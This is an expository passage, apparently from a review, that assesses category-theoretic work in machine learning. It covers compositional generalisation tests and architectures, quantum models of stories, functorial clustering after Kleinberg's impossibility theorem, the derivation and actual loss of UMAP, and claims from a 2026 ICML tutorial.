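Let Z be the set of four propositions, f the function that picks out the lover and g the function that picks out the beloved. Then u must send "John loves Mary" to (John, Mary) and "Mary loves John" to (Mary, John). A mind that reversed the order for only one of the propositions would break the equations. The product functor is right adjoint to the diagonal functor, which sends each object X to the pair (X, X), and this adjunction guarantees that u exists and is unique.

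Phillips and Wilson apply the same idea to an experiment with 48 people. Participants saw one of four three-letter strings with one of two shapes and had to predict which string came next. In one task, a square turned NEJ into POB and a circle turned NEJ into BEJ. Later tasks had new strings and shapes but the same hidden structure, so two answers were enough to work out the other six. Participants made an average of 2.00 errors in eight trials with one structure and 2.67 with another. Two errors are close to the minimum, because the first two answers are guesses. Phillips and Wilson treat each task as a set with operations acting on it. The transfer from one task to the next is then a homomorphism, and the first two answers determine which homomorphism it is.

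The uniqueness of u depends on f and g, which already identify the lover and the beloved in all four propositions. The account therefore explains why the capacities belong together once a mind has these functions, but not how it comes to have them, which Phillips and Wilson treat as a separate question. Their account also gives no reason to prefer symbols, since vector spaces form a category with products too. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network learns such a structure or needs an engineer to build it in.

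### The first tests

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the best-known test, SCAN, in 2018. A network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the training data include "jump" only on its own, and the network must then translate "jump twice" or "jump around left". The networks of the time mostly failed. In a similar test, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen's COGS (2020), a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) still cites the SCAN result as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning flexibly.

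Early results on whether more data or larger models would help were mixed. In *-CFQ* (2020), which uses questions about a database, new combinations remained hard at every training size, although more data kept reducing the errors. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), Qiu and colleagues found in 2022 that after further training on such a task, larger language models did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. When the models only saw examples in their prompt, larger ones did better, but still not as well as smaller models with further training.

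### Drawing loops from words

Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, attributes these failures to the architecture and builds an alternative. In logic, a higher inductive type is a specification that can describe a space by its basic loops and the ways one loop deforms into another. Sargsyan turns each part of the specification into a part of a network.

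The networks draw curves. Take two circles, A and B, that touch at one point, a space called the wedge of circles. The word "abb" means "go once round A and then twice round B". A decoder is a network that turns a word into a list of points along the curve. Sargsyan's compositional decoder has a small network for each letter and joins their drawings end to end, so

D(vw) = D(v) ⊕ D(w),

where vw is the word v followed by w and ⊕ joins two curves. This is strict factorisation, and it holds for every setting of the weights. The rival decoders were a transformer and a recurrent network, in which one letter can affect how the network draws another.

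All three trained on the six words of one or two letters, and Sargsyan tested them on words of up to ten letters. Sargsyan computed the error by dividing each curve into one segment per letter and averaging the squared distance from each point in a segment to the nearest point in the correct segment, and vice versa. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Decoder | Error, 2 letters | Error, 6 letters | Error, 10 letters | Segments on the right circle, 2 letters | Segments on the right circle, 10 letters |
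|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.152 | 0.411 | 0.537 | 33% | 14% |
| Recurrent | 0.010 | 0.173 | 0.297 | 67% | 11% |
| Compositional | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 100% | 100% |

On ten-letter words, the compositional decoder's error is a tenth of the transformer's. But the transformer put only a third of its segments on the right circle even for words of a length it had trained on, so its failure did not begin with longer words. The training loss may explain this, because it compares whole clouds of points and ignores their order. For the word "ab", a decoder that draws B and then A scores as well as one that draws A and then B. The test error does depend on the order, which the compositional decoder gets right by construction. More training on the same loss could not have taught the other two models the order, and when Sargsyan doubled their training time, their errors on ten-letter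 words fell only to 0.491 and 0.282.

The compositional decoder's error also grows, although Sargsyan's theory predicts it should level off. Some of the growth may occur because every decoder outputs 64 points, which leaves only about six per circle at ten letters.

On a torus, the surface of a ring, going round the two basic loops, a and b, in either order is equivalent, so ab = ba. On ten-letter words, the compositional decoders had errors of 0.77 to 0.80 and the others 1.54 to 2.09. One of the others used attention, had 3.4 times as many parameters and received information about positions derived from the same theory. But the longer test words all had their a's before their b's, and the compositional decoders only counted the letters, so this experiment doesn't test how the decoders handle order.

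The most specific evidence comes from the Klein bottle, a closed surface on which going round loop b reverses the direction of loop a. In symbols, ba = a⁻¹b, where a⁻¹ is a travelled backwards. Sargsyan added a small network that learns to deform the drawing of ba continuously into the drawing of a⁻¹b. These are the errors at ten letters:

| Decoder | Words with every a before every b | Words that use the relation |
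|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Compositional | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| Compositional, with learned relation | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The learned relation cut the error by 46% on the words that use it and made almost no difference on the others, as we would expect if the relation rather than the extra parameters caused the improvement.

### What the attention theorem excludes

Sargsyan also proves that no decoder that combines letters through softmax attention, the standard kind in transformers, can satisfy both strict factorisation and descent, whatever its weights. Descent requires a decoder to give the same output for words that the relations make equal, such as ab and ba on the torus.

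The argument starts with two different words, v and v′, that have the same meaning. By factorisation and descent, replacing v with v′ in the word wv must leave the drawing of w unchanged. But attention updates each letter of w with a weighted average over all the letters, including those of v. Softmax never makes a weight exactly zero, so the replacement changes the drawing of w.

The theorem as stated has an exception. Attention averages vectors that a matrix V produces from the letters, so if V is zero, no information passes between letters. The remaining layers can then send every letter to the starting point of the loop. This decoder is useless, but it satisfies both equations. The computer-checked part of the proof covers only the general conflict between mixing and factorisation, not the step from softmax to mixing.

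The theorem also sets a higher standard than the compositional decoder meets. For attention, descent means exactly equal outputs, but Sargsyan's decoder only has to make them equal up to a learned deformation. Suppose it draws ab as a list of 32 points for a followed by 32 points for b. The list for ba has these two blocks in the opposite order, so the lists are equal only if the drawings of a and b are identical. On the torus, Sargsyan's decoders give equal outputs for ab and ba, but only because they first put the letters in a standard order. D(ba) is then the drawing of a followed by that of b, which breaks strict factorisation because b's drawing should come first.

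Most of the argument needs only factorisation. An appendix proves, without using any relations, that attention violates factorisation for almost all weights, because the drawing of one part depends on the letters of another. Only this version applies to the wedge of circles, which has no relations between its loops. It amounts to saying that a network which exchanges information between parts does not process them separately. Separate processing suits loops, because the shape of one loop does not depend on the next letter. But in "A man is walking in the park. He whistles", understanding the second sentence requires information from the first.

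Neither result prevents a transformer from approximately satisfying the equation. If attention shifts each point of a drawing by a millionth of the drawing's size, the equation fails, but the error is too small to measure. Sargsyan acknowledges that transformers can learn approximate composition, but argues that nothing in their architecture guarantees it for longer words. Whether it carries over to them is therefore an empirical question.

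### Stories on a quantum computer

DisCoCirc extends DisCoCat's treatment of sentences to whole texts. Each person in a story is a wire in a string diagram, each verb is a box on one or two wires, and later sentences attach to the wires that earlier ones leave. Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, used a functor to turn such diagrams into quantum circuits. In their stories, people walk in some direction, turn, or follow one another, and the question is whether two of them end up going the same way. If Bob walks north, Alice walks south, Alice follows Bob, and Bob turns around, the answer is no.

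Duneau and colleagues trained the circuits for the individual words on an ordinary computer, with stories of up to eight people. With two possible directions, the model answered every question correctly for up to 20 people. With four directions, its accuracy stayed above 80%. They used the stories of 9 to 20 people to choose among versions of the model, so those stories were not an independent test. They then ran 129 two-direction stories with 21 to 30 people on Quantinuum's H1-1, a computer that uses 20 trapped ions as qubits, and found no significant drop in accuracy. Without reusing qubits, the largest circuit would have needed 108.

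The learned circuits were only approximately right. Thirty half-turns should leave a person facing the original way, but applying the learned circuit 30 times had nearly the same effect as applying it once. Each turn is therefore off by about 6 degrees. A functor joins these circuits exactly, but their errors still add up.

A transformer, a recurrent network and GPT-4 all scored about 50% on stories with 9 to 20 people, the same as guessing. *Quantum Compositional NLP for Arabic* (2026) cites this as a measurable advantage that contemporary language models do not match. But the only language model in the comparison was GPT-4, as of April 2024, and Duneau and colleagues state in an appendix that no fair direct comparison is possible. Their model treats every name as the word "person", while names made up about 62% of the other networks' vocabulary in the two-direction stories. Duneau and colleagues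 also built some facts into the circuits, for instance that going in the opposite direction means following and then turning around. The transformer reached only about 66% on its own training stories, so it had not learned even those. They propose a fairer test, with many copies of each story under different names.

The task does not need a quantum computer, because a short program that stores one direction per person can answer every question. Quantum hardware becomes useful only because the model represents a story as a quantum state, which takes exponentially more computation to simulate as the story grows.

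In *Mu-DisCoCat*, Abbaszadeh, Moore and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to pictures and captions such as "cube left of cone". The training data included every shape and relation, but not the combinations in the test. In simulation, their best model scored 85.88%, while a baseline built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, scored 50%. However, their best model received a list of ones and zeros naming the two objects and their relation, not the pictures themselves. When the full-size model received CLIP's image features instead, it scored 50% or 55%, depending on the encoding. A smaller version, adapted for IBM's Marrakesh quantum processor, reached 72.69% in simulation. They warn that the models and the baseline differ greatly in size, and they claim no quantum advantage.

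### Composition from data and scale

Lake and Baroni, who had reported the failures on SCAN, later tried to get the same skill from an ordinary network. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a standard transformer on a long series of small language puzzles. The meanings of the words changed from puzzle to puzzle, so the network had to work them out from a few examples and then combine them. It generalised about as systematically as people did. Its architecture had no built-in rule for composition, but Lake and Baroni had designed the training to reward composing.

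Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, used even simpler networks, without attention. In each of their main tasks, the trained network must reproduce the outputs of a small network. That small network is built by adding up the weight matrices of a few modules from a fixed collection. With three modules per task and six possible strengths for each, a collection of 16 modules gives 120,960 tasks, and a collection of 32 gives 1,071,360. As they increased the number of training tasks and the size of the networks, performance on held-out tasks became nearly perfect. The number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

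They also prove that a plain network can approximate the whole family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Doubling the modules from 16 to 32 multiplies the tasks by almost nine but only about doubles this part of the network, so learning the structure takes far fewer neurons than memorising the tasks. When networks generalised, a linear map could recover the modules of a new task from their hidden states, so the networks had learned to separate the modules. The method fails if a module never appears in training, or if one group of modules never appears together with the rest.

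In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that more images of the same combinations did not help networks generalise to unseen combinations, but a greater variety of concepts and combinations did. Accuracy on unseen combinations fell by between 27% and 95% in their experiments. In *COGITAO* (2025), networks with 1, 5 and 25 million parameters, all trained on 100,000 visual puzzles, generalised about equally well.

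Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, explain why such studies often disagree. They trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters. In one set of experiments, each of the six functions replaced every letter with another using a fixed table. Transformers trained only on the final outputs got every new sequence of functions wrong, at every length from two to six. At length six, training included 80% of the 46,656 possible sequences.

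Adding a function that does nothing made the same kind of transformer almost perfect. If f and g are two of the functions, then by the identity law of a category, "f, nothing, g" and "nothing, f, g" are different sequences that compute the same function. The transformer had already learned that function from another sequence, so it composed nothing new. For string operations such as sorting and extracting vowels, accuracy rose from near zero to between 70% and 80% as more of the test sequences had an equivalent in the training data. Similarly, when Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, predicted the output of programs, training on other programs for the same function helped a great deal, while training on different functions helped little.

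This flaw does not explain Redhardt and colleagues' success, because their definition requires different choices of modules to give different tasks. But their modules are added together within one layer, whereas Pruthi and colleagues' functions run in sequence, each using the result of the one before.

Transformers that were also trained on the intermediate results, and wrote them out, were nearly perfect on new sequences of the trained length. Each step then requires applying only one familiar function to a string already written out, so the step-by-step procedure provides the composition that the layers had failed to learn. These transformers became unreliable on sequences much longer or shorter than those in training, or when functions appeared in unfamiliar positions.

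Building in composition saves data when the designer knows the parts and the rule for joining them. Sargsyan's decoder, for example, needed only six words. Ordinary networks need broad coverage, but the designer doesn't have to specify where one part ends and the next begins. None of these experiments compares the two approaches fairly on one task. Sargsyan declined to run the loop decoders on SCAN, or networks designed for SCAN on loops, because the tasks are too different.

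### Is function approximation near a hard limit?

At the AAAI conference, Mahadevan (2026) claimed in *Rethinking AI* that methods based on approximating functions are reaching "a hard limit on their performance", and proposed that AI researchers extend functors instead. Mahadevan's evidence was a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues on transformers' failures at compositional tasks, a 2025 experiment by Vafa and colleagues, and Judea Pearl's argument that observational data alone cannot answer causal questions.

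The ARC-AGI scores in the previous section do not fit Mahadevan's claim. Without Symbolica's agent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost three times as high on ARC-AGI-2 as its predecessor, and within months GPT-6 Astra far outscored Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, although on a different set of games. These models are neural networks that learn by gradient descent. Their scores cannot prove that no limit exists, but they rose steeply where the claim predicts they should level off.

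The other two pieces of evidence are sounder but support a narrower conclusion. The network in Vafa and colleagues' experiment predicted the orbits of planets very well without learning that a force pulls them towards the sun. This is a good reason not to assume that a network with accurate predictions has learned the correct mechanism, but the experiment tested one network trained on orbits. Pearl's argument applies to any method that learns only from observation. In the drug example, two causal models fitted the same records of doses and recoveries but led to opposite advice, and fitting a functor to those records could not have shown which model was correct either.

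Mahadevan argues for functors because a function known on a few points has no canonical extension to more points, whereas a functor can have one. The left Kan extension is canonical in this way, but it left the salt plant's new table of alarms empty. To predict the alarms, a learner still needs data or an assumption about them that someone has chosen.

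## New results or new notation: clustering and UMAP

The most common objection to applied category theory is that it restates known results in harder language. Wentworth, who had written an introduction to the subject, complained in an online discussion that its applications mostly take the form "look we can formalize X in the language of category theory" and lead to little else. Wentworth still hoped for better applications. Another participant already found category theory useful, because they had often discovered a mistake in an idea when they tried and failed to express it categorically.

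We can test the objection case by case by looking for any of four things:

- a theorem that nobody had proved before;
- a proof that only one method meets some stated requirements;
- an algorithm that would not otherwise exist;
- an error that the categorical treatment caught.

Nobody can be sure what researchers would have invented without category theory, so an algorithm's origin in category theory is only suggestive evidence. The additive error bound for causal abstractions counts as a new theorem, and so does the theorem on attention and factorisation, apart from its exception. A known result in new notation meets none of the four tests, even if the notation is convenient.

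### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Clustering divides data points into groups according to the distances between them. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered three modest requirements for a clustering method:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the clusters.
- Richness: every possible division of the points into clusters is the result for some choice of distances.
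- Consistency: shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between clusters does not change the clusters.

No clustering method satisfies scale invariance, richness and consistency together. By richness, a method that did would put all the points in one cluster for some distances d, and each point in its own cluster for other distances e. Suppose three points have distances 3, 4 and 5 in d and 10, 10 and 10 in e. Dividing e by 10 gives 1, 1 and 1, and by scale invariance the points stay separate. But shrinking the distances in d also gives 1, 1 and 1, and since d puts all the points in one cluster, consistency requires them to stay together, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any number of points above one, because we can always divide e by a number large enough to make every distance smaller than those in d.

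### Clustering as a functor

*Persistent Clustering and a Theorem of J. Kleinberg* (Carlsson and Mémoli, 2008) replaces Kleinberg's requirement with a different one. It compares clusters to the connected pieces of a space. A continuous map sends two points joined by a path to two points that are also joined by a path.

For data, their objects are finite sets of points with distances, and an arrow from X to Y is a function f that never increases a distance:

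d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′).

A clustering method is a functor if, for every map f from X to Y that does not increase distances, f(x) and f(x′) share a cluster in Y whenever x and x′ share one in X. Moving points closer together or merging them must therefore never break up a cluster.

Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Classifying Clustering Schemes*, prove that this requirement almost determines the method. Suppose a functor, given a dataset of only two points, puts them in one cluster exactly when their distance is at most δ. Then on every dataset it must be single linkage with threshold δ, which puts two points in the same cluster exactly when a chain of data points connects them in steps of at most δ.

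Four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 6, and δ = 2. Two other points, p and q, are 2 apart and by assumption form one cluster. The function that sends p to 0 and q to 1 does not increase their distance, so 0 and 1 must be in the same cluster. The function that sends p to 1 and q to 3 does not increase it either, so 1 and 3 must also be in the same cluster. The points 0, 1 and 3 are therefore all in one cluster, even though 0 and 3 are 3 apart.

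To show that 6 is separate, let p and q be two points 3 apart, which puts them in different clusters. The map that sends 0, 1 and 3 to p and 6 to q increases no distance, because 6 is at least 3 from each of the other points. If 6 shared a cluster with any of them, p and q would have to share one too. The only possible answer is therefore {0, 1, 3} and {6}.

The 2008 version does not fix δ, but returns the clusters for every threshold at once:

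| Threshold | Clusters |
|---|---|
| below 1 | {0}, {1}, {3}, {6} |
| from 1 to below 2 | {0, 1}, {3}, {6} |
| from 2 to below 3 | {0, 1, 3}, {6} |
| 3 and above | {0, 1, 3, 6} |

Other common methods are not functors. Complete linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their farthest pair of points. Carlsson and Mémoli apply it to three points with AC = 3, BC = 4 and AB = 5. At threshold 3.5, A and C are together and B is alone. If B moves so that AB = 2 and the other distances stay the same, A joins B first, and C is then too far from B to join them. A and C have separated although no distance grew, which violates functoriality. An analyst might find this result reasonable, since A is now closer to B than to C, and so might reject functoriality as a requirement.

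Kleinberg's three requirements remain incompatible when clustering methods are treated as functors. Single linkage with a fixed threshold satisfies richness and consistency but not scale invariance. If we double all the distances in the example, the points are at 0, 2, 6 and 12, and the clusters for δ = 2 become {0, 2}, {6} and {12}. In the 2008 version, Carlsson and Mémoli require only that doubling the distances doubles the thresholds in the table. In the 2010 paper, they prove that only two functors satisfy strict scale invariance. One puts each point in its own cluster, and the other puts all points in a single cluster.

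### Chaining and the choice of arrows

Single linkage has a weakness called chaining, in which a few stray points join clusters that an analyst would keep apart. For example, points at 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8 look like two groups of three with a stray point between them, but single linkage with δ = 2 puts all seven in one cluster because the point at 4 is at distance 2 from both groups.

The requirement that determined the method also causes this weakness, because an arrow may send a dense crowd of points to a single point, so a functor cannot treat crowds and single points differently. Carlsson and Mémoli therefore also study a smaller category, whose arrows never send two points to the same place, and which allows many more methods. One such method uses a test shape, for example three points at distance 2 from one another, and puts two points together if a chain of copies of this shape links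 them. A copy may be smaller than the original but must have three different points. In the example, 0, 1 and 2 form a copy, and so do 6, 7 and 8. The point at 4 belongs to no copy, so the clusters are {0, 1, 2}, {4} and {6, 7, 8}.

They prove that a clustering functor can be generated by a set of test shapes exactly when applying it again to any one of its clusters leaves that cluster whole. If the set is finite, the method is equivalent to single linkage on recomputed distances, so existing software can run it. Their classification also covers relatives of DBSCAN, a popular method that looks for dense regions.

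At the other extreme, if the only arrows are relabellings that preserve every distance, any rule that ignores the labels is a functor. Whether functoriality allows one method, a large family of methods or almost any method therefore depends on the choice of arrows.

By the four tests, clustering is a success for category theory. The uniqueness theorem and the classification by test shapes are real results, although Carlsson and Mémoli acknowledge that a 1971 book had already characterised single linkage in another way. Single linkage is much older than either paper. The best evidence that category theory led to a new algorithm is *Rank-based linkage I* (2023), which reports that the functorial view suggested its clustering method. The method uses rankings, such as "x is more like y than like z", instead of distances. The paper proves that the method is a functor and examines what happens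 when two experimenters merge their data.

### Deriving UMAP

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) draws data with many measurements per point as a map in two or three dimensions. Biologists often use it for gene activity in individual cells. In *UMAP* (2018), McInnes, Healy and Melville derived the method from geometry and from Spivak's work on fuzzy simplicial sets. A simplicial set describes a shape by its points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and by how these fit together. In a fuzzy simplicial set, each piece also has a strength between 0 and 1, and no piece is stronger than any of its faces.

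The derivation has five steps:

1. Assume that the data lie evenly over a curved surface. Points that seem sparse in some region must then be the result of a wrong unit of distance there, so each point gets its own unit.
2. Build a separate space for each point, which records only the distances from that point to its k nearest neighbours. All other distances are infinite. In Jardine's *Fuzzy sets, presheaves, and topological data analysis*, the arrows between such spaces are functions that never increase a distance, as in clustering.
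3. Turn each space into a fuzzy simplicial set with a functor that Spivak defined.
4. Take the union of these fuzzy simplicial sets. If an edge has strength a as seen from one end and b as seen from the other, its combined strength is a + b − ab.
5. Place the points in the plane, calculate strengths there too, and move the points until the two sets of strengths agree as closely as possible.

The third step uses an adjunction between two functors. R turns a fuzzy simplicial set into a space with distances, and S goes the other way. They are adjoint if, for every fuzzy simplicial set K and space X, the arrows from R(K) to X correspond one to one, and naturally, to the arrows from K to S(X).

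R turns a single edge of strength a into one of length −ln a. An arrow from the result to X can send the edge's ends to x and y only if d(x, y) ≤ −ln a, or equivalently a ≤ e^(−d(x, y)). So S must join two points at distance d with an edge of strength e^(−d).

In the actual calculation, UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, ρ, and divides by a scale σ:

strength from i to j = exp(−(d(i, j) − ρ) / σ).

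UMAP sets σ for each point so that the k strengths add up to log₂ k. With k = 4 the sum is 2, and a point with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 2 and 2 has strengths 1, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. A point in a sparser region, with neighbours at 10, 20, 20 and 20, has the same strengths, because each point has its own unit of distance.

The exponential in this formula comes from choosing −ln a as the length for strength a. If R turned strength a into length 1/a − 1 instead, the same argument would give the strength 1/(1 + d). So the derivation from the adjunction does not pass the uniqueness test, unlike the derivation of single linkage from functoriality.

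### What the UMAP program optimises

Let μ be the strength of an edge in the data and ν its strength in the drawing. The published loss for the pair is

−[μ ln ν + (1 − μ) ln(1 − ν)],

which is smallest when ν = μ. The first term pulls the two points together and the second pushes them apart. Most pairs have μ = 0, so the full loss contains an enormous number of pushes. To save time, the program picks edges with a probability equal to their strength and pulls their ends together. For each edge it then pushes one end away from m randomly chosen points, with m = 5 by default.

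Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated what this sampling does on average. (They let the randomly chosen points move away too, which hardly affects the drawings.) The weight of the push is no longer 1 − μ but

w = (dᵢ + dⱼ)·m / (2n),

where n is the number of data points and dᵢ is the total strength of the edges at point i, usually close to log₂ k. The loss is now smallest when ν = μ/(μ + w). With 10,000 points and k = 15, w is about 0.002, so the program aims for these strengths:

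| Strength in the data | Target in the published loss | Target in the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.981 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.998 |

The program therefore tries to reproduce little more than which points are neighbours. The carefully derived strengths hardly affect the target.

Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this in experiments. They ran UMAP in two dimensions on 1,000 points from a flat ring, starting from the original positions. Although the data needed no reduction, the ring shrank almost to a thin circle. The published loss was 70,235 for this layout, worse than the 62,959 for a layout in which all points are infinitely far apart. Böhm and colleagues had earlier minimised a close approximation of the published loss, and the points flew apart. On a dataset of worm cells, Damrich and Hamprecht also reversed the strengths, so that the farthest of a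 point's neighbours counted most and the nearest least. The layout was similar to the one with the usual strengths and, in their judgement, slightly better.

"On UMAP's True Loss Function" tentatively attributes UMAP's success to its sampling, which makes the total attraction and total repulsion between points roughly equal. Under the published loss, repulsion would dominate.

Later work supports their analysis. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) also finds that the published loss repels points too strongly and that the program applies only a small fraction of that repulsion. *Navigating the Effect of Parametrization for Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) defines UMAP by a sampling loss, without simplicial sets. *Understanding UMAP* (2024), from the Topos Institute, an organisation devoted to applied category theory, describes the theory as "not at all necessary" for explaining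 the algorithm people use, and points out that McInnes and colleagues themselves gave a plain computational description.

The theory has also developed separately from the program. *Stability for UMAP* (2020) replaces Spivak's functor with the Vietoris–Rips construction, which is equivalent for topological purposes and easier to handle. *Fuzzy simplicial sets and their application to geometric data analysis* (Barth, Fahimi and colleagues, 2024) generalises the adjunction and refines UMAP's constructions for visualising data.

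UMAP arguably would not exist without this theory, since its inventors built the algorithm from it, and people have used it to draw millions of maps whether or not the inventors were right about why it works. But the adjunction was already Spivak's, and the categorical treatment did not reveal the mismatch between the published loss and the program. Damrich and Hamprecht found the mismatch by calculating averages. The adjunction covers only the construction of the connection strengths, and the mismatch arose later, in the step that draws the map.

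### Surveys and the ICML 2026 tutorial

Surveys of the field mostly offer frameworks as evidence. *Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning* (2025) updates the earlier survey by Shiebler and colleagues. It covers gradient-based learning, probability and invariance, and adds work on toposes, which are categories that resemble the category of sets and have their own internal logic. It describes gradient descent, momentum and Adam as lenses, which puts known optimisers into one format and is new notation by the four tests. According to the introduction, toposes will bring better dimension reduction, more interpretable models and better analysis of changing data, but the survey supports none of these claims with an algorithm or a measurement.

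de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, describe reinforcement learning and several other designs for general agents in one categorical language. They want to compare what each design can guarantee. This first paper concentrates on the formal descriptions, and leaves the empirical evaluation of agents to a work plan. A theorem that one design can do something another cannot would pass the first test.

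The most extensive claims come from a July 2026 tutorial at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. *Unifying Attention and Diffusion with Kan Extension Transformers* (Mahadevan, 2026) interprets attention as a left Kan extension, which gathers local pieces into a whole, and diffusion models as right Kan extensions, which look for a whole that satisfies many constraints. The interpretation alone restates these methods in new terms, but the tutorial also presents theorems and experiments.

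One theorem concerns software that combines local estimates into a global claim. If every two estimates of the same quantity differ by at most ε, and enough evidence supports them, their weighted average is within ε of each. For example, any weighted average of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55 lies between 0.50 and 0.55, so it is within 0.05 of all three. The theorem is correct, but it is an elementary fact about averages.

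A second result is a training method based on commuting diagrams. It penalises the network by the squared distance between the results of two routes that should agree. In a course project on 4×4 Sudoku, this gave an eightfold speedup over an ordinary transformer. Penalising broken constraints can help a network, but this experiment does not show whether the method works on larger problems, because there are only 288 completed 4×4 grids.

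Another experiment concerns edits to the written instructions that guide AI agents. Some edits help only in a certain order, and checking every ordered pair with a language model takes considerable computation. Mahadevan uses an easily computed measure of order dependence to choose which pairs to check. For nine kinds of repair to a set of causal claims about coffee, this reduced the checks from 73 to 19. The final score remained at the maximum of 1, while 19 randomly chosen checks gave 0.645. With eight different language models, the number of checks fell by the same amount, but the final scores ranged from 0 to 1.

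The tutorial applies the same idea to adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a language model. If two adapters add the matrices A and B, the effect of their order depends mainly on the commutator AB − BA. Adding the commutator's size to the training loss made the model's outputs about 3.4 times less sensitive to the order on one text collection, while the ordinary loss rose by only 0.009. This is a usable algorithm with a measured benefit. However, commutators are older than category theory, and a programmer could add the penalty without knowing any category theory.
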